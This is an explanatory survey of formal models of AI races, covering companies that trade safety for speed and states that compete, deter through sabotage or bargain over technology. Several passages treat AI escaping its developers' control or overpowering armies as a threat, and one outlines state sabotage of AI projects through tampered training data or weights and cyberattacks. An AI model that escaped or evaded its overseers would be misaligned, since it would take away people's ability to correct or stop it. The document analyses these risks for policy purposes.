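In O'Keefe and colleagues' example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion. It would owe $488 billion in total: nothing on the first $268 billion, about $24 billion on the next band and $464 billion on the rest. The promise would cost much less when signed. If the company had a 1% chance of earning such profits every year from 2060, the expected cost in 2019 would be about $650 million, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015.

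Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added such a promise to *Racing to the precipice*. The winner gives away a share $\tau$ of its prize. Companies may not like where the money goes, so the model includes a "donation enmity", $e_{wc}$. At 0, a company values the donation as much as keeping the money, and at 1 it considers the donation as bad as a disaster. A successful winner now gets $1 - \tau e_{wc}$, while each loser gets $(1-\tau)(1-e) + \tau(1-e_{wc})$. The companies behave exactly as in the original model, except that enmity falls to

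$$e \times \frac{1-\tau}{1-\tau e_{wc}}.$$

The next table applies this to two companies with public capabilities, an enmity of 1, $\mu = 2$ and a donation enmity of 0.2. The payoffs are averages over all possible capabilities.

| Share pledged | Enmity after the pledge | Probability of disaster | Each company's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 42% | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.92 | 39% | 0.32 |
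| 50% | 0.56 | 25% | 0.49 |
| 100% | 0 | 0% | 0.80 |

Both companies do best if they promise to give everything away, because the prize is then much more likely to exist. In this example they would gain from a full pledge at any donation enmity below 0.71. Bova and colleagues find that companies have more to gain from a pledge when the race is more dangerous, for instance because it has more competitors or higher enmity.

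Bova and colleagues find that a leader usually would not back out of its pledge once it knew it was ahead, unless its lead was already large enough for complete safety. Suppose the lead allows a safety level of only 0.5. With a donation enmity of 0.2, a pledge of 56% of the prize would be just enough to make complete safety the leader's best choice, and would raise its expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.89. The leader might want to negotiate a large early pledge down, but it would still prefer that pledge to none.

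O'Keefe and colleagues' scale is much too weak to have this effect. The company in their example would give away just under 10% of its profits, which in the table lowers the risk of disaster only from 42% to 39%. Since the top rate is 50%, no company could owe more than half its profits. The scale might still help people who lose their jobs a good deal, but a windfall clause meant to stop a dangerous race would have to take far more of the prize.

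The agreement would also need every serious competitor to join, since a company outside it could keep everything it won. Bova and colleagues suggest a contract that takes effect only once all of them sign. Enforcement is harder, because a company that had just won a race to transformative AI might be powerful enough to obstruct the courts. The winner must also be able to divide the prize. Profits are easy to share, but a state that raced for military supremacy could hardly give part of it away.

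## Models of races between companies

In *Racing to the precipice*, each team chooses a level of safety once and then either wins or loses. Real companies also decide how to divide their resources, when to release a product and how fast to develop the next one, and their decisions may depend on how long they expect the race to last. Later models each cover one of these decisions. In these models, more competitors generally make a race more dangerous, but the results conflict on whether to restrict computing power.

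### Short and long races

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary game theory, which studies how behaviour spreads when less successful players copy more successful ones. It simulates a population of 100 developers who race each other in pairs. A race lasts $W$ rounds. In each round the two developers split revenue $b$ according to their speed, and the first to finish the last round wins a much larger prize, $B$.

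Safe developers pay a cost $c$ in every round. Unsafe developers avoid this cost and work $s$ times as fast, but face a probability $p_r$ of a disaster that wipes out everything they have earned. Inspectors may also catch them in any round, in which case they lose that round's revenue. A third type of developer starts out safe and then copies whatever its opponent did in the previous round.

In one of Han and colleagues' examples, the race lasts 100 rounds, the prize is 10,000 and revenue is 4 a round. The prize is worth 100 a round, so revenue hardly matters. The table gives a developer's expected share of the prize, with the figure scaled up for unsafe developers because they finish sooner.

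| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is safe** | $1/2$ | 0 |
| **Developer is unsafe** | $s(1-p_r)$ | $s(1-p_r)/2$ |

Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if $p_r > 1 - 1/s$. But safe behaviour tends to spread only if it pays better on average against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals. That requires $1/2$ to exceed $\tfrac{3}{2}s(1-p_r)$, or

$$p_r > 1 - \frac{1}{3s}.$$

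If unsafe developers are 50% faster, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. When the risk of disaster is below 33%, developers cut corners and are all better off. Above 78%, they become safe without regulation. In between, unsafe behaviour spreads although everyone would do better if everyone were safe. At a risk of 60%, for example, an unsafe developer gets 0.6 against a safe rival, more than the 0.5 from mutual safety, but two unsafe developers get only 0.3 each, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. At 70%, cutting corners against a safe rival yields only 0.45, less than mutual safety, so the game becomes a stag hunt, but developers still drift towards unsafe behaviour.

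Regulating a short race therefore helps only in the middle range of risk. With more than two competitors, this range extends upwards until safety no longer spreads by itself at any level of risk. This is because a larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe developer, who then wins the race.

In a race of a million rounds, the same prize is worth only 0.01 per round, so revenue matters far more. Suppose safety costs 1 a round, the risk of disaster is 60% and inspectors catch unsafe behaviour 10% of the time. A developer then earns more by being safe, whatever its rival does. Speed brings a larger share of the revenue, but the gain doesn't make up for a 60% chance of losing everything.

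Strict inspection can backfire in a long race if the risk is low. If the risk is 10% and inspectors catch half of all unsafe behaviour, two unsafe developers would earn about 1.35 each per round and two safe ones only 1. Safe behaviour still spreads, because a safe developer takes all the revenue whenever inspectors catch its unsafe rival. If inspectors caught only 10% of unsafe behaviour, it would spread and each developer would earn about 1.78. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should sometimes encourage risk-taking.

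That conclusion depends on the model's weakest assumption, that only developers matter. "Social welfare" in the model is the developers' average payoff, and a disaster harms the developer that causes it and, in an extension, its competitors too. A company might sensibly accept a 10% chance of losing its own profits, but taking the same risk could be indefensible if the disaster also killed bystanders.

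### Racing when nobody should want to win

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that split limited resources between speed and safety. Investing in speed improves a firm's chance of building AGI first, while investing in safety slows the firm down but lowers the risk of "doom", a catastrophe that hits every firm.

In one model, dividing the same total resources among more firms shifts the industry towards speed. Suppose the industry's total speed is 100 units and a firm's chance of winning equals its share of that total. With two equal firms, one extra unit of speed raises a firm's chance of winning by about 0.5 percentage points. With six, the gain is about 0.8 points, because rivals hold a larger share for the firm to take. As in *Racing to the precipice*, a firm with more rivals also has less reason to worry about its own recklessness,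 because it is less likely to win.

If there are enough firms, they race even though building AGI has a negative expected value for the firm that builds it. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so the firm might as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026). UChicago Harris is the public policy school where two of the three economists work.

Suppose AGI carries a 30% risk of doom. Safe AGI is worth 10 to the firm that builds it and nothing to the others, and doom is worth $-40$ to every firm. Building AGI is then worth $0.7 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 40 = -5$, so every firm would prefer that nobody built it. But if a rival is going to build it anyway, staying out is worth $-12$, so building it first is better. With fewer firms, each would spend more on safety and the risk would be lower. In this example, building AGI has a positive expected value if the risk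 is below 20%. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call the number of firms at which the value turns negative the critical market size.

Making the catastrophe worse may not stop the race. If each firm stood to lose 400 in a catastrophe instead of 40, building AGI would be worth $-113$ and letting a rival build it $-120$, so going first would still be better by 7. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reports a similar result about when firms deploy AGI: the loss from a shared catastrophe cancels out of each firm's decision. The loss cancels exactly only if a firm's participation leaves the overall risk unchanged. If joining the race raised the risk from 30% to 32%, a firm that stood to lose 400 would rather stay out. Executives who are frightened of AGI may therefore race anyway if they think their own company adds little to the danger.

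The same logic can explain why executives call for regulation while spending billions on development. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that firms may favour common rules because these relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety, and not purely out of public spirit.

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but it lowers the risk of doom when the market is below the critical size and raises it when the market is above that size. Impatience is a plausible explanation. When AGI is worth having, firms skimp on safety partly because they want it soon. Richer firms will reach it soon anyway, so they gain less by hurrying. When AGI has a negative expected value, firms have some reason to delay it, which restrains them a little. This restraint weakens if the whole industry is rich, because AGI will arrive soon whatever any one firm does.

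The weakest assumption in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) is probably that firms don't respond to each other as the race goes on. Fudenberg and Koh describe the model as a static game enriched with market structure. Above the critical market size, every firm would like all of them to stop, but whether they do depends a good deal on whether they can see each other stopping, which a static game cannot capture.

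### Releasing too early or too late

A company can also cut corners by releasing a finished product before testing it properly. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model two companies that each decide whether to release an AI system now or test it first and perhaps release it later. Each system may be unsafe, and the two may share a flaw because companies build AI in similar ways. In the model, an unsafe system causes a disaster as soon as a company releases it, and the company then withdraws it. A company that releases a safe system early keeps most of the market if its rival enters later.

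Suppose a company with the whole market earns 100 per period from a safe system and loses 100 in liability from an unsafe one. Companies that enter together split these amounts equally. There is a 55% chance that both systems are unsafe and a 45% chance that both are safe, and testing would reveal which. Immediate release therefore loses money on average in the first period, and the companies jointly do best if both wait. The next table gives one company's expected profit over both periods.

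| Early company's later market share | Both wait | Both release early | Releases alone | Waits while rival releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 22.5 | 17.5 | 26 | 9 |
| 70% | 22.5 | 17.5 | 21.5 | 13.5 |
| 60% | 22.5 | 17.5 | 17 | 18 |

If the company that releases early gets an 80% share, the two companies face a prisoner's dilemma and both release too soon. At 70%, they are in a stag hunt, in which each will wait if it expects the other to wait. Choi and colleagues attribute early release in this case to "fear of missing out". At 60%, both wait.

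Companies are more likely to release a system prematurely when their technology is similar. If one company's system is safe, the other's probably is too, so they can expect to compete later, which makes an early lead worth more. In the example with an 80% share, making the two risks independent would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

When tests are unreliable, companies may instead wait too long. Suppose there is a 60% chance that both systems are unsafe, tests catch only three-quarters of unsafe systems, and a company that releases before its rival would keep 60% of the market. Early release is valuable in this case because it shows whether both systems are safe. If both companies release early, each expects to earn 10, compared with about 7 if both wait. But if only one releases early, it expects to earn 4 and the company that waits expects 16. Each company therefore expects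 to earn more by waiting, whatever its rival does, so both wait.

Choi and colleagues generally find that as the chance that systems are unsafe increases, the main problem changes from companies releasing them too early to companies waiting too long. At very high risk both problems disappear, because companies would wait whether they competed or cooperated.

A wait that is too long for the companies may be good for everyone else. If a disaster would greatly harm society, it is usually best for neither company to release early. Choi and colleagues suggest making companies liable for a share of the harm equal to their share of the benefits. For example, if customers gain twice as much from a safe system as the company earns, the company would pay a third of the damage. This would align the companies' joint interests with the public's, but each company could still gain by releasing before the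 other, so Choi and colleagues also see a case for direct regulation.

The weakest assumption here is that companies can withdraw an unsafe system after one period of harm. A company can shut down a chatbot that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded. A system that escaped its developer's control might also be impossible to withdraw. A company that learned from experience that such a system was unsafe would learn it too late to be of much use.

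### The prize and the shared hazard

Gan models three companies that each choose a fixed share of their computing power to spend on capability research. The first company to get through the takeoff period has the best chance of winning a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three. Gan uses this model to divide the extra risk into the part caused by competition for the prize and the part caused by companies' disregard for each other's losses.

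Most of the numbers are assumptions, and several come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

| Quantity | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Number of companies | 3 | AI Futures Project's example |
| Takeoff period when companies race | 18 months | AI Futures Project's example |
| Probability of catastrophe when they race | 75% | AI Futures Project's example |
| Computing power for research when they race | 50% | Assumed |
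| Computing power for safety | 5% | Assumed |
| Growth in computing power | Doubles every six months | Assumed |
| Prize as a share of the companies' total value | 50% | Assumed |
| Effect of a one-year head start on the odds of winning against a rival | 2.5 times as high | Fitted so that racing companies choose 50% research |
| Takeoff period under a common rule | 69 months | Calculated |
| Probability of catastrophe under a common rule | 5.8% | Calculated |

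The model takes the speed and danger of the race as given and calculates how much they would change if the companies' incentives changed. It therefore doesn't predict how fast companies will race or how dangerous that will be.

Gan asks how much safer another month of delay must make the world before a company will accept it. Under a common rule, the companies accept the month if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points, enough to make up for receiving their profits a month later. A company that counts only a third of the hazard it creates requires a reduction of 0.75 points. Racing adds another 7.5 points to the required reduction, because a company that delays alone gives its rivals a better chance of winning. A racing company therefore refuses any delay that lowers the hazard by less than about 8.3 points a month.

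The contest and the disregard for rivals' losses can each operate without the other, which gives four cases.

| Contest for the prize | Companies count all the hazard they create | Research share | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Yes | Yes | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No | No | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| No | Yes, as under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

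The share of the risk attributed to the contest depends on whether one removes the contest before or after the other force, companies' disregard for each other's losses. Ending the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction from removing both. If companies already count all the hazard they create, ending the contest lowers the risk from 33% to 6%, or 39% of that reduction. The two forces multiply each other, because a company that counts only a third of the hazard behaves as if every benefit of speed, including a better chance of the prize, were three times as large.

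If the probability of catastrophe in a race is 25% instead of 75%, the contest explains 69% of the reduction when removed first and 20% when removed second. If that probability is below about 12%, or the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest makes the companies choose the assumed 50% research share. Gan's percentages therefore depend on a scenario that many people would dispute.

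Full openness would slow the race as much as a common rule. If every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, which would end the contest. Each company's research would also advance all the companies equally, so each would bear the full hazard of its own contribution. Gan acknowledges that in practice companies may publish late or keep some results private, either of which would restore part of the contest, and that foreign rivals can read whatever they publish. Gan also interprets the hazard as AI that escapes its developers' control, so the calculation leaves out criminals who might misuse published findings.

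If only one company slowed down, it would achieve much less. If it cut its research share to the 0.06% that the common rule would set, its two rivals would cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe would fall to 57%, which is about a quarter of the reduction under a common rule. Smaller unilateral cuts achieve 28–30% of what the same cut would achieve if all three companies made it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic that a credible commitment by one firm would lead the others to slow down. In Gan's model with three companies, rivals respond to a small cut by slowing down only if the prize is worth more than three times what each company keeps regardless of who wins.

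The common rule looks so effective largely because Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months however slowly AI improves. Over 69 months it would grow almost 3,000-fold, so 0.06% of it would then exceed all the computing power the companies started with. Investors might not pay for such growth while capability barely advanced. Gan also considers rules that delay the end of takeoff by at most twelve months. The best of these lowers the probability of catastrophe only to 47%.

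### Mergers, computing-power limits and subsidies

The models fairly consistently support mergers, although Armstrong and colleagues found exceptions in 2013. In Gan's scenario, the probability of catastrophe is 53% with two companies, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. But each company in the model has its own computing power, so going from three companies to two also removes the third company's chips. A merged company would keep both sets of chips and might move faster. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues come closer to modelling a merger because they hold the industry's total resources fixed, and they also find that consolidation makes the race slower and safer.

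Merging the two companies in Choi and colleagues' model would remove the temptation to release early and the incentive to let a rival go first. The merged company would still ignore any harm beyond its liability. None of these models fully accounts for what customers would lose to a monopoly, so they can't show that a merger would be worthwhile overall.

Limits on computing power could make AGI more dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' results imply that cutting every firm's resources makes AGI safer in a crowded industry but more dangerous in a concentrated one. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have the resources for both safety and new capabilities. A government that merged the leading companies and then rationed their chips might undo part of the merger's benefit.

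Jensen and colleagues reach a similarly conditional result with a different argument. When computing power costs more, companies buy less of it for both capability and safety. Less capable systems may be easier to make safe, but companies also do less safety work. If capability and safety each grow with the square root of computing power, higher prices reduce the risk only when $\theta$, the rate at which capability makes safety harder, is above 1. Nobody has a reliable estimate of $\theta$ for frontier AI, so it is unclear whether a general tax on chips would reduce the risk. Gan's common rule avoids this problem because it limits only the share of computing power that goes to capability research.

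In Gan's model, more safety work reduces the risk, but companies respond by racing faster. If all three companies had to devote 25% of their computing power to safety instead of 5%, they would raise the share they use for research from 50% to 75%, leaving less for customers. The probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. Combining the same safety share with a common rule on research would reduce it to 4%. Companies would also speed up if a subsidy made safety research more productive, which would cancel between a quarter and a third of the improvement.

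Subsidizing companies' safety work may also do little when the prize is close. In Han and colleagues' short race, safety work costs 1 per round and the prize is worth 100 per round, so even a full subsidy would barely change anyone's decision. A subsidy could matter a good deal in their long race, where safety work costs a quarter of each round's revenue.

Jensen and colleagues consider a subsidy that makes computing power cheaper for one company, which can use it for either capability or safety. A small subsidy can raise the risk because the company may use it mainly to compete. A large enough subsidy leaves its rivals no realistic chance of winning, so the company can concentrate on safety. When greater capability makes safety much harder to achieve, subsidising the more productive company is better, because helping the less productive one catch up would make the race closer. Subsidising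 the more cautious company reliably helps only if it is much more cautious than its rivals.

A government could instead run its own AGI project that put safety before speed. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that such a project could improve matters directly and encourage private firms to be more careful. It would also add a competitor to the race, so the benefit depends on the project staying cautious even when it falls behind.

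## Models of races between states

A government that ran its own AGI project would compete with other governments as well as with companies. It would have more to lose than a company, because a state that comes second may end up at its rival's mercy. A company in that position loses sales, but its staff can find other jobs and its chips can be put to other uses. States also have no court to enforce their agreements, so a contract like the windfall clause would bind them only as long as each saw an advantage in keeping it.

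### The security dilemma

A state that arms only to protect itself can frighten its neighbours into arming too, which political scientists call the security dilemma. This can happen even when all the states want peace, because none of them can be sure that the others do.

Suppose two states face the stag hunt described earlier, in which each holds back only if it is at least two-thirds sure that the other will. Each thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival wants domination and will race whatever happens. If that were the only risk, each would see an 80% chance of restraint and hold back. But if each also thinks there is a 20% chance that a peaceful rival would race out of fear, the probability of restraint falls to 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. This is below the two-thirds threshold, so both race.

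In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Matthew Rendall and two colleagues give several reasons why AI could make this problem worse. Inspectors can't count AI the way they count missiles, and tests of what it can do are imprecise. Each side may therefore overestimate its rival, or overestimate itself and risk a war it expects to win. Some analysts also fear that AI could find the submarines and mobile missile launchers that nuclear powers rely on to retaliate after an attack. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could keep these weapons hidden even from a superintelligence. But a state that believed its weapons were vulnerable might still use them early in a crisis.

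### Deploying now or waiting to learn

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model two states that can wait until they understand a dangerous technology better. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and may move up a level at the end of each period. Each period, it decides whether to deploy the technology and how powerful a version to use. A state at level two can deploy a level-two version, which is more likely to win the race, or a level-one version, which it understands better and which is less likely to cause a disaster. A state at level three can win without any risk. Winning is worth 0 and a disaster −1. Losing is worth $-e$, where $e$ is enmity, and is always better than a disaster.

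Suppose both states are at level two and plan to wait for level three. Each has a 50% chance of winning, so its expected payoff is $-e/2$. One of them now considers deploying a level-one version early. This has a probability $p$ of ending the race, which includes a probability $d$ of disaster. Early deployment pays if

$$\frac{pe}{2} > d.$$

If $p$ is 20% and $d$ is 1%, a state with an enmity of 0.6 gains 0.06 by avoiding a possible defeat and loses only 0.01 from the risk of disaster, so it deploys. Both states would wait only if enmity were 0.1 or less.

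A state that has fallen behind may take much larger risks. In another of Stafford and colleagues' examples, a state at level one has an 11% chance of causing a disaster each time it deploys, while a state at level two could use an equally powerful version with only a 1% risk. The table shows a simplified case in which the state that is behind is certain to lose if it waits and gets a single attempt if it deploys.

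| Laggard's chance of winning if it deploys | Enmity | Payoff from waiting | Payoff from deploying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 0.4 | −0.40 | −0.43 |
| 9% | 0.8 | −0.80 | −0.75 |
| 1% | 0.8 | −0.80 | −0.81 |

The laggard gambles only when it badly wants to avoid losing and has a realistic chance of winning. If it caught up, it could compete with far less risk. A close race can therefore be safer than one with a clear leader, the reverse of the result in *Racing to the precipice* when capabilities are public. A dangerous laggard can also make the leader less careful, because the leader may deploy early to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. When enmity is lower or the laggard is far behind, the laggard waits, and the risk rises if it catches up.

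Stafford and colleagues think reducing enmity may be a more effective way to make such a race safer than having other countries help one side. Such help could in principle work, by letting the laggard catch up or the leader pull further ahead, but they warn against reading the results as a case for it. Helping a laggard that is far behind might simply bring it close enough to gamble. The model also assumes that knowledge grows at a fixed pace, so it leaves out spending more on research, one of the most obvious things racing states do.

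### When a safer technology raises the risk

States may use a technology more boldly once it becomes safer. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, one state starts at level two and the other at level one. If the most powerful version that each state can build has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster, both wait and deploy a more cautious version only if the trailing state catches up. If that chance is below about 17%, both deploy their most powerful version immediately.

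With these numbers, suppose safety research cuts the risk of the most powerful versions from 22% to 16%. The overall risk of disaster rises from about 4% to about 17%, because the states now deploy versions they previously considered too dangerous. More safety research would then reduce the overall risk, but even if it cut the risk of each deployment to 5%, the overall risk would still be about 5%, slightly higher than at the start.

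Fully autonomous weapons could follow this pattern. Stafford and colleagues observe that major powers have held back from fielding them for fear of terrible mistakes, but might field them if they became somewhat more reliable. They suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety results until the results would reduce the risk substantially, or work on making less powerful versions safer. Safety research is less likely to backfire when enmity is high, because states may already be deploying their most powerful versions.

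This advice would be hard to act on. Researchers would need to know how much risk each government was willing to accept, and governments have good reason to keep that secret. States might also deploy the technology even if a researcher held back a useful result.

### Openness and decisiveness

As *Racing to the precipice* found, information about capabilities can make a race more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that this depends on decisiveness, which is how much a small lead raises the chance of winning. They keep the 2013 model's scores, but the higher score no longer guarantees victory. A state whose score is ahead by $x$ wins with probability

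$$\frac{1}{1+\exp(-mx)},$$

where $m$ is decisiveness. If $m$ is 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning and a lead of 0.5 gives a 95% chance. As $m$ grows without limit, even the smallest lead guarantees victory, and the model turns into the original one.

Publishing capabilities gives states more reason to cut corners on safety if it shows that they are close, and less if it shows that they are far apart, since the laggard then has little hope of winning and the leader has little to fear. Between two evenly matched states, giving up a small amount of safety $\varepsilon$ raises the chance of winning by about $m\varepsilon/4$, where $m$ is smaller when luck plays a larger part. Giving up 0.01 therefore gains about 5 percentage points if $m$ is 20, but only 1 point if $m$ is 4.

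When each state knows only its own capability, the danger comes mainly from weak states, which add precautions more slowly as decisiveness falls. Public information is therefore usually safer than private information, except in highly decisive races. In an example with an enmity of 0.9, the two are equally dangerous when $m$ is about 6. Part of the 2013 result still holds: a race in which states don't even know their own capability is always at least as safe as one in which each knows only its own.

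Decisiveness can change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 an atomic bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries still published important results on nuclear fission. By 1942, American officials could forecast fairly accurately how long the remaining work would take, and they spent heavily and in secret. Scientists tested the bomb in 1945, although some still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere.

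Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the effects of information with four other cases.

| Case | What the rivals knew | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles, late 1950s | American officials wrongly believed they were far behind | The United States built missiles in a hurry |
| Satellites, 1957 | The launch of Sputnik showed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead | The United States launched its own satellite four months later |
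| South Africa's nuclear weapons programme | Other states did not know how far it had got | Its progress set off no race |
| States that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty | They knew they were far behind the nuclear powers | Most did not try to build nuclear weapons |

In the missile race, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Accurate information about Soviet weakness might have prevented much of the build-up. These cases show how the mechanisms could work, but four chosen examples can't establish how often they do. Many countries also had other reasons to do without nuclear weapons, such as protection by a nuclear-armed ally.

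If developers can reliably predict what extra computing power will achieve, an AI race may be quite decisive, and publishing capabilities could then be dangerous. But secrecy would still make agreements harder to reach, an effect that both this model and the 2013 one leave out.

### Trading technology for restraint

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model an agreement that needs no court. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear technology and checks that they are not building weapons with it. In the model, two states do research that brings immediate benefits and may lead to transformative AI, which here means any breakthrough that changes the strategic balance. The research sometimes causes accidents that harm both states.

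Under the agreement, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the agreement, both return to the outcome without an agreement, which is often a race. The leader gains because it is certain to get the breakthrough first, and the laggard gains because it gets useful technology without paying for research. There are also fewer accidents because only the leader is testing anything new.

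When ordinary advances in AI are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up racing without any agreement. When they are worth more, an agreement is sometimes possible only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too small nor too large. In one example, a laggard one discovery behind would rather race, and a leader three or more discoveries ahead would rather keep its technology to itself, so they can agree only if the gap is exactly two.

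Higher stakes can make agreement easier because they give the leader more reason to avoid a race. The agreement works at a gap of two if the harm from losing is roughly four times the value of an ordinary discovery, but if the harm is about equal to that value, the leader refuses to share at any gap.

The leader could instead pay the laggard to stop its research, but such a deal can fail. While the laggard does no research, the leader moves further ahead, until the leader no longer needs to pay. A laggard that expects this has reason to start racing before it falls too far behind, and a leader that expects the laggard to race may never start paying. Sharing technology avoids this problem because it keeps the laggard close enough to threaten a race.

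The agreement can survive poor monitoring. If the breakthrough is probably a long way off, or accidents would be very harmful, a laggard may gain too little from secret research to pursue it, even if the leader cannot detect it. When the laggard can't observe the leader's discoveries, the leader can promise to share something at fixed intervals. But this version can collapse even if nobody cheats, because the laggard can't distinguish a leader that has made no discoveries from one that is withholding them.

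Stafford and Trager compare the arrangement to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most countries gave up nuclear weapons and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. The original American and Soviet proposal only covered stopping the spread of weapons. After countries without them objected, the superpowers added guarantees of civilian help. Only nine states now have nuclear weapons, although about 40 could build them. But some research finds that countries that receive civilian nuclear help are more likely to pursue weapons.

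Transformative AI would be a harder case. A government that accepts the deal has to let its rival get the breakthrough first. In the model, this lowers the laggard's payoff by a fixed amount in each later period, a loss that better technology can make up for. A state that expected its rival to use the breakthrough to disarm it would probably refuse any such offer. AI that helps with research could also help a state catch up in secret much more than a civilian reactor helps a state build a bomb.

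### Does the race defeat itself?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence are reasons not to race. Supporters of racing assume that the first state to build a superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. If both assumptions are true, a rival would consider the project a threat to its survival and might attack it before it was finished.

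A state could avoid this danger in three ways, but each has a problem. Its rival might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then the rival would not be racing and the state would have little reason to hurry. The state might hide its project, but that would be hard if the project needed enormous data centres. Or the rival might hold off because it thought it could win, but then the race would be so close that neither state would have time to spare for safety.

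Winning the race would also be dangerous. An AI that could overpower every army would be most dangerous if its makers lost control of it. One state would probably get that far ahead only if AI improved too quickly for others to catch up, which would also leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. Even if the AI stayed under control, the few people in charge of it would have as great an advantage over their own country as over its enemies, so an American project meant to protect democracy might end it.

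In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues made the related argument that a racing state risks losing the race, starting a war or losing control of AI. They are less sure that a preventive attack would follow, because politicians might dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and would hesitate to attack a nuclear power over a project that looked harmless. The same disbelief could lead politicians to ignore the risk of losing control. An attack would become more likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

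These arguments work best against people who expect a decisive advantage. A government that expected only a stronger economy and somewhat better weapons would have less to gain from a race, but also less reason to fear an attack. Even if both states would prefer restraint, it may not be safe for either to hold back first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing may be justified if the other side is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible, partly because each state's choice influences the other's.

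Supporters of racing also argue that slowing AI down would slow safety research, because researchers need advanced AI to study and to help with their work. This is a fair argument against stopping too early but a weaker one for racing, since researchers also need time to study each system before someone builds the next.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect rivals to interfere with any attempt at domination, but they think the threat of interference could keep the peace. They call the situation mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. No state would try to build a superintelligence alone because it would expect rivals to disable the project, fearing that the builder might dominate them or lose control of the system.

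A state could begin by spying on its rival and then secretly tamper with training data or model weights. If that failed, it could launch an open cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the data centre, and finally threaten other targets. Hendrycks and colleagues think bombing would probably be unnecessary. They also doubt that a state could protect itself. Burying a data centre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and push the cost of the project into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Hackers and disloyal staff could still damage it.

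"Superintelligence Strategy" considers deterrence through threats of sabotage more realistic than a voluntary pause, because armed forces want some of the abilities that would trigger a pause. It also rejects an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence, which satellites could easily see. To keep deterrence stable, it recommends that states make clear in advance what would provoke each kind of attack, build large data centres away from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks an ordinary commercial service by mistake. AI inspectors might eventually check a site and report only whether it complied, which would reduce the risk of leaking secrets.

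Nuclear deterrence has a clearer trigger than deterrence against AI projects. A government knows when a nuclear weapon has hit one of its cities, but it may not know when a rival's research has become intolerable. It might attack a harmless project, or wait until a dangerous one has already succeeded. Training runs also go wrong without sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that this helps saboteurs hide, but it could also lead a government to retaliate for an attack that never happened.

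Sabotage might not work for long, either. Rendall and colleagues report disagreement about whether cyberattacks could stop a major project, and bombing a nuclear power's data centres could start the war that deterrence is supposed to prevent. Katzke and Futerman cite a series of war games simulating AI races, in which states that were behind regularly turned to military conflict. This is a little evidence that rivals would interfere, but it doesn't support the hope that the threat of interference alone would be enough.

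The threat would also do little about dangers that fall short of a bid for domination. A company could still release a poorly tested model that no foreign government considered worth attacking.

### The case for a democratic lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in 2024 that democracies should build the most powerful AI first. Aschenbrenner feared that a dictatorship with superintelligence could make its rule permanent. Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies to gain "robust military superiority", which might lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

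They also argued from safety. As Rendall and colleagues recount, Aschenbrenner thought that a healthy lead, unlike a close race, would let the United States slow down at the critical moment, use some of its lead for safety work, and then negotiate an international safety agreement from a position of strength.

The formal models partly support this. In *Racing to the precipice*, a leader whose capabilities are public can take more precautions as its lead grows. But in Stafford and colleagues' model, a lead is safer only if the laggard gives up or waits, and a hostile laggard with a realistic chance of winning may gamble instead. Democracies might be more careful than dictatorships if their leaders care more about avoiding casualties. But Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a state that cares more about avoiding disaster takes fewer precautions against a reckless rival than against a careful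 one, so a democracy racing a dictatorship would lose some of the caution that made its victory attractive.

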